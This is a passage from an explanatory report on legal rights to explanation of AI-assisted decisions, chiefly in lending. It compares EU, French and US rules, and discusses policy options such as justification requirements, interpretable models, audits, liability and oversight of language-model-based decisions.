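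This right is broader than the GDPR's in that it also covers decisions a person makes with the help of a system's output. But it may require a shallower explanation. On a plain reading, the bank has to explain how its officer used the score and what the refusal was based on, but not necessarily how the model arrived at the score.

### Did the Omnibus postpone Article 86?

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July. Articles 13 and 14 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts from 2 August 2028.

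Article 86 still applies from the Act's general date, so people have formally had this right since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date is unchanged except for provisions with their own dates.

People affected by AI decisions may be unable to use the Article 86 right to an explanation for some time, because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 111(2), as amended, is a further obstacle. It exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the Chapter III rules apply, unless the design changes significantly from that date on. Until 2 December 2027, this covers every Annex III system in use. The exemption applies to the whole Act except its bans on certain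 practices, so on a literal reading it also removes Article 86.

The literal reading seems stronger, but someone who wants an explanation now could reasonably reply that legislators chose carefully which provisions to postpone, left this one alone and presumably meant it to have some effect. A court ruling or official guidance will probably have to settle the matter.

The exemption could also last well beyond 2027. According to the Omnibus's recitals, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. If a supplier sells its first copy of a credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, a bank that buys the same model in 2029 could still be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

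### When another law already gives the right

Article 86(3) limits the right to cases where EU law does not already provide it. If a credit agency's score effectively decides an application, the applicant can use the GDPR as the CJEU interpreted it in CK's case, so Article 86 adds little or nothing. But if a manager rejects a job applicant after reading her CV and a software-generated ranking, the GDPR right probably does not apply, so Article 86 could matter a great deal.

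Member states must apply the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation includes the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also state her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her credit must tell her without delay and, where applicable, mention that it used automated processing.

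The word "involves" matters because it extends the directive to cases where a loan officer reads a score and then makes up his own mind, whereas the GDPR right applies only to solely automated decisions. For most consumer loans, the directive will therefore fill the gap that Article 86 was meant to fill, more than a year before Article 86 is likely to have much effect. But the directive does not cover loans secured on a home, so Aisha, the mortgage applicant whose bank had the wrong figure for her debts, could not use it. A borrower's position also depends partly on what her own country has enacted, because a directive works through national laws.

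Article 11 of the EU's Platform Work Directive gives platform workers, such as delivery riders, a similar right to ask for an explanation of decisions that an automated system takes or supports. Member states must put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 went further for public bodies. A person subject to an administrative decision based on an algorithm can ask how and how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, and what operations it carried out. She can also ask for the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights as applied to her case. The law has exclusions, for example for national security. Unlike Article 15 of the GDPR, it clearly covers algorithms that only assist an official.

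### Specific reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before the term XAI existed. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

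The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender cannot just tell her that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. A typical reason is that her card balances are too high compared with her credit limits. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against her. The lender must give the real reason even if its connection to repayment is not obvious to her.

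The duty is the same whether a person, a formula or a neural network made the decision, so nobody has to argue about whether it was solely automated. The applicant learns less than CK was entitled to, since the lender need not explain its procedure or what would have changed the result. But a short list that includes "level of debt" could prompt her to check the lender's record of her debts.

Lenders also have some freedom to choose which reasons they give. The commentary allows a lender to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the earlier linear loan formula produced the following averages.

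| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at the cut-off | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 150 | 210 | 160 |
| Missed payments | −120 | −120 | −30 |
| Years in current job | 20 | 10 | 24 |

She falls short of people at the cut-off only on income, by 60 points, but when she is compared with all applicants, her largest shortfall is 90 points on missed payments. The commentary allows either method, so the choice of baseline can affect the reasons given in a refusal letter, just as it affected the Shapley values.

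### Do the bureau's circulars on algorithms still stand?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, twice addressed refusals based on algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In effect, lenders could not lawfully refuse people using a model whose refusals they could not explain. Circular 2023-03 stated that lenders using the checklist of common reasons on the bureau's sample form could not tick the nearest box if the real reason was something else.

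The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents the bureau withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025).

The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, which still require specific and accurate reasons, and it does not show that the bureau thought the circulars were legally wrong. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau's position is that it should withdraw even lawful guidance and reissue it only if that is necessary to reduce the burden of compliance. NCLC explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. A lender that cannot say why its model refused someone still has a legal problem, although the bureau has withdrawn its written statement that complexity is no excuse.

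### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that covered high-risk systems used in decisions about loans, jobs, housing and other matters. If a decision was unfavourable, the deployer had to tell the person the principal reasons, how and how much the system had contributed, and what kinds of data it had used. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. In August 2025, legislators postponed the law's start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes. The 2024 text shows what Colorado set out to require, but may not match what a lender there must do now.

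The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making became final in September 2025. They cover businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and lending. People can ask for information about the technology's logic and how the business used its output in their case. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Bank customers may gain little, because California's privacy law largely exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

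### Who must explain what, to whom and when

| Rule | Who must explain | What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The company that makes a solely automated decision, including a credit agency whose score is decisive | The procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data | The affected person, on request | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The provider of a high-risk system | How to interpret, use and oversee the system | The deployer and its staff | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
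| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer of an Annex III high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The affected person, on request, if no other EU law gives the right | Formally since 2 August 2026, but perhaps without effect until December 2027 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender | The creditworthiness assessment, including the logic and effect of automated processing | The consumer, on request | From 20 November 2026, through national law |
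| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | The platform | A decision that an automated system took or supported | The worker | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| French Digital Republic Act | The public body | The algorithm's contribution, data, parameters and operations | The affected person, on request | In force |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The lender | The specific principal reasons for refusal | The applicant, with the refusal or on request | In force, with notice of the decision generally due within 30 days |
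| California privacy regulations | A business that largely replaces human judgement in a significant decision | The technology's logic and how the business used its output | The consumer, on request | By 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
| Colorado AI law, as passed in 2024 | The deployer of a high-risk system | The principal reasons and the system's contribution | The person who received the unfavourable decision | Start postponed to at least 30 June 2026 |

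## What can policy require while explanation methods fall short?

The laws on explanation let each lender choose its own method, but none of the usual methods meets every legal requirement. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) compared explanation methods with the requirements of several areas of European law, including data protection, product liability and the checks that company directors must make before relying on advice. Each area required different properties, and current methods did not fully provide them. Their main weakness was correctness, which is close to faithfulness.

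### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) give lenders a more specific guide in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, which scores ten explanation methods that work on any kind of model.

1. A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each article requires. Under Article 86, for example, an explanation should include only inputs that influenced the output, leave out none that did, stay much the same when the input changes slightly, and be short. It should also, to some extent, resist manipulation.
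2. The researchers rated each method from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers then changed every one of them after reading the literature.
3. They averaged the ratings within three categories (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), and then averaged the categories. A method gets zero if it explains the wrong kind of thing, such as the whole model when the article concerns one decision.

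Within a category, the score is

Σ λₛ × ratingₛ / Σ λₛ

where each rating is divided by 5, and λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. The next table applies this to Article 86. RuleSHAP approximates the model with if-then rules chosen with the help of SHAP values, and DiCE searches for several different counterfactuals.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Shortness | Article 86 score |
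|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranks first for the instructions and oversight that Articles 13 and 14 require (0.84) and for the technical documentation that Article 11 requires (0.76).

The ratings only compare the ten methods with each other, so a lender cannot conclude from SHAP's lead that it satisfies Article 86. Sovrano and colleagues say that the scores are not proof of compliance. SHAP's lead also depends on its two perfect ratings for faithfulness, which assume exact Shapley values. Even exact values can credit an input that the model ignores, as happened with the diabetes model. If those two ratings were 3 instead of 5, SHAP would score 0.67 and fall just behind anchors. The ranking held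 when the researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not test how errors in the ratings would affect it.

### How a lender can comply on paper

A faithful explanation may be useless to the person who gets it. *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), repeats an example from an association of insurance supervisors. An insurer uses SHAP to tell a customer that her premium depended 40% on her driving history, 30% on her type of vehicle and 20% on her location. She cannot tell from this whether her driving history raised or lowered the premium, whom the insurer compared her with, or what is in her record. If the insurer has put someone else's accident in her file, the 40% may be correct and she will still not discover the mistake.

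Leonelli (2026), citing earlier legal scholarship, notes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that rights to explanation are weak because they typically do not require the explanation to be faithful to the model. The CJEU's demand for the procedure "actually applied" is stricter, but an authority can enforce it only by testing explanations against the model. An official who checks only that every refusal letter gives a clear and specific reason will also approve letters that give a false one.

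### Asking for reasons instead of calculations

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) calls formal compliance of this kind a "regulatory fiction" and argues that lenders should justify their decisions to consumers. A judge who relies on an expert cannot simply write that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should have to meet the same standard. The bank would set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that leads from them to the refusal.

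A letter of this kind might tell an applicant that repayments on three existing loans take 45% of her income, and that the lender refuses anyone above 40% because such borrowers default more often. She could check whether the number of loans is correct, or argue that 40% is too strict for someone with her savings. Górski believes the EU's Consumer Credit Directive already requires this, because lenders must explain the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. *How should an explanation be?*, a 2025 study, also treats justification as a requirement separate from explainability.

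A lender could refuse an applicant because of her postcode but tell her the reason was her debts. Górski hopes to have language models draft the justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules, but a fluent model could make a false reason very convincing. A regulator could guard against this by sampling refusals, changing the fact that each letter relies on, and rerunning the lender's model. If the model still refuses the applicant when her repayments are lowered to 30% of her income, the letter has left out at least one other obstacle.

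Having to justify a decision also limits the lender's freedom somewhat. The lender must adopt a reason it is prepared to defend, and a black-box score does not contain one.

### Requiring models that people can read

An interpretable model's stated reasons come directly from the calculation that produced the decision. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for requiring such models in 2019. As Leonelli summarises it, she argued that post-hoc explanations are unstable, often unfaithful and no basis for accountability, so people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that if a second, readable model matched a black box completely, the original would no longer be a black box, and the lender might as well use the readable model.

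Researchers disagree about how much accuracy the lender would lose. *Explainable AI for financial risk management* (2024) calls a trade-off "inevitable" and illustrates it with a diagram that ranks types of model. Like DARPA's notional curve, the diagram does not measure lending models. The pneumonia researchers did measure accuracy. Logistic regression did clearly worse than neural networks, but two decades later the more flexible readable model slightly outperformed a collection of decision trees. So the loss may depend a great deal on how well the readable model is built.

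Loan records resemble those patient records more than they resemble photographs, because each entry already means something to a person. Górski also cites research in which banks tended to choose simpler models that were accurate enough. This suggests that lenders can often accept the lower accuracy, although they may also choose simple models to please their supervisors.

Even if a readable model is right only half a percentage point less often, a lender that decides 20,000 applications a year will make 100 more mistakes. But its applicants and staff can see the rule. If that helps them find and reverse more than 100 mistakes they would otherwise have missed, fewer wrong decisions will remain than under the more accurate model. The number of wrong decisions that remain would be a better test of the policy than accuracy alone, but nobody seems to have measured it.

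A ban on black boxes would do the most harm where readable models are much worse, as in London's example of the program that misses three times as many tumours. A better rule would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the black box. A lender would have to build the best readable model it can, then show that the black box beats it by a margin that matters to applicants. Gilliéron (2025) reports in *Explainability of an AI system* that the FSI paper sets a similar standard, under which a complex model should perform clearly better than simpler ones.

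### Accepting less explanation in return for safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let financial institutions use complex models with limited explainability if the models perform better and the institutions manage the risks. Their safeguards include frequent testing and ongoing monitoring, according to GRIP's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, as well as human supervision and automatic shutdown, according to Gilliéron.

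A review of guidelines on managing model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States found that most don't mention explainability. They do expect senior managers to understand their bank's models and independent staff to validate them. A model that nobody can explain also tends to get a high risk rating, so banks face more demanding checks on the models they are least able to understand.

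Regulators disagree about what a bank should do when it buys a model and cannot see how it works. American guidance from 2011 let banks in this position rely more on testing how the output changes with the inputs and on comparing the model with others. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says that a purchased model is not fit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. Applied strictly, this standard would rule out most commercial language models. In a British survey, half of respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used because other companies had supplied it.

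Banks also use models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. For these models, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators could restrict complex models to certain kinds of risk or set an output floor. Suppose a bank needs £100 million under a standard formula but only £50 million under its own model. With a 70% floor, it must hold £70 million. The floor limits the damage from a mistake in the model even if nobody finds the mistake.

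These safeguards protect a bank and its depositors better than they protect an applicant. Monitoring won't reveal how many good borrowers a lender has refused. To find out, the lender could approve a random sample of applicants just below its cut-off. If it lent £5,000 each to 200 of them and 50 repaid nothing, it would lose £250,000 in principal and learn that the other 150 were good borrowers. A regulator might reasonably require this of a large lender that insists on using a black-box model. Human supervision is a weaker protection, because the experiments on overreliance give little reason to expect loan officers to catch most of a model's errors.

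A lender could offer applicants a counterpart to an output floor by publishing a few simple conditions and promising a loan to anyone who meets them, whatever the model's score. The model would decide only the remaining cases. The lender would bear the losses from people who meet the conditions and then default.

The insurance supervisors offer another compromise, which is to use a simple model as the main one and a complex model only to challenge and refine it. If a lender's two models disagreed on 5% of 20,000 applications, its staff would have 1,000 cases to review and could still explain the other 19,000 with a readable rule.

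### Records, audits and liability

The AI Act's Article 11 will require the provider of a high-risk system to document its design, logic, parameters and performance. This documentation helps a regulator assess the whole system, but resolving a dispute about one refusal also requires the kind of dated records that Piernot found missing. Some complex models update automatically as new data arrive, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it unclear what counts as a change to such a model. Regulators would have to settle this before they could say which versions a lender must keep.

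Good records are worth requiring even from lenders that already provide explanations, because without them nobody can rerun the same model with one fact changed. The records don't show why a model produced a score, and keeping them means holding refused applicants' personal data for longer, which creates a privacy risk.

An independent auditor could use the records to run such tests. Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify its performance without claiming to explain it. This suits tumour detection better than lending. An auditor could judge a lender's refusals by real outcomes only if the lender had run an experiment like the one with 200 loans.

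Audits are also better at finding common faults than rare ones. Suppose one refusal in 200 is wrong in a way that only a close look would reveal. The chance that a random sample of 200 refusals contains at least one of these is

1 − (199/200)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and the auditor would still have to recognise it. She would probably detect a general bias against one district, but an applicant with an unusual problem needs a way to raise it herself. Access can be an obstacle too, since companies that license their models to banks may not want to explain them to outside validators.

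Liability law can help when the harmed person cannot prove what went wrong. The EU's Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant normally has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. But a court must presume either or both of these points if she shows that they are at least likely and technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, even after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

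Suppose a hospital's software had learned the asthma rule, and the hospital relied on it to send home a patient with asthma, who then came to serious harm. She could not explain how the software had calculated her risk. But if an expert showed that adding asthma to a patient's record lowered the estimate, she would have a good argument that the software was probably defective. The drawback of easing her burden of proof is that manufacturers will sometimes pay for harm that their products did not cause, and may charge more or withdraw useful products as a result.

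This directive does not help a refused loan applicant, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not financial loss or discrimination on their own. Legislators could extend the same idea to lending by requiring the lender to prove that a refusal was sound once the applicant shows that it was probably mistaken. Evidence that many equally accurate models would have approved her might be enough to start such a case. The lender would then have to address her ability to repay, which is what she wanted it to consider.

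### When the system is a general-purpose language model

A lender can replace a scoring model with a readable formula, but no such formula can replace a language model that answers questions on any subject. Leonelli writes that Rudin's advice belongs to a time when people could still choose between an interpretable model and a black box, and that large language models have removed this choice in many areas.

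Leonelli would instead separate the language model's work from the decision itself. The proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of facts joined by arrows, with probabilities that show how each fact depends on others. In a decision about welfare benefits, it would work like this:

1. Experts and officials decide which facts matter, such as employment, income and residence, and how they are related.
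2. The language model reads the claimant's documents and proposes a value for each fact.
3. The network checks whether the values fit together and, if they don't, sends a question back to the language model.
4. The network calculates the probability that the claimant is eligible, and a language model puts the result into words.

The claimant could then dispute a particular fact or arrow. Similarly, a lender could have a language model read payslips and bank statements, then use the linear loan formula to make the decision.

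Leonelli presents an untested design and describes the step from text to facts as unsolved. If the language model reads "employed until March" as "employed", the network may detect no inconsistency and reason correctly from a false fact. The design is still an improvement, because a claimant who sees the list of facts can spot the error much more easily than she could in a neural network. But someone has to list in advance the facts that bear on the decision, so the design could not cover a person who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job to look after her father.

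General-purpose models are also harder to certify. An auditor can test a credit model on loan applications, but certifying a general-purpose model for that task gives little evidence of how it will handle a medical record or a tenancy dispute. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Singapore's financial regulator found that correct answers for testing some newer uses of generative AI in banks can be difficult to identify. A company also needs to store the text the model produced, because running the prompt again may produce a different answer.

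It is also unclear how far the Product Liability Directive will help people who rely on a language model's output. The directive treats software as a product, but not information. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, a court may have to decide whether the harm came from defective software or from the information itself.

The developer of a general-purpose model can still document its training, report test results, keep old versions available for investigators and tell customers which uses it has not tested. Only the company that uses the model for a particular decision can explain why that use was reasonable. A bank that has a language model assess loan applications should therefore have to justify its choice and show how it tested the model on such applications. It could not leave this to the developer, who may not know that the bank is using the model for this purpose.
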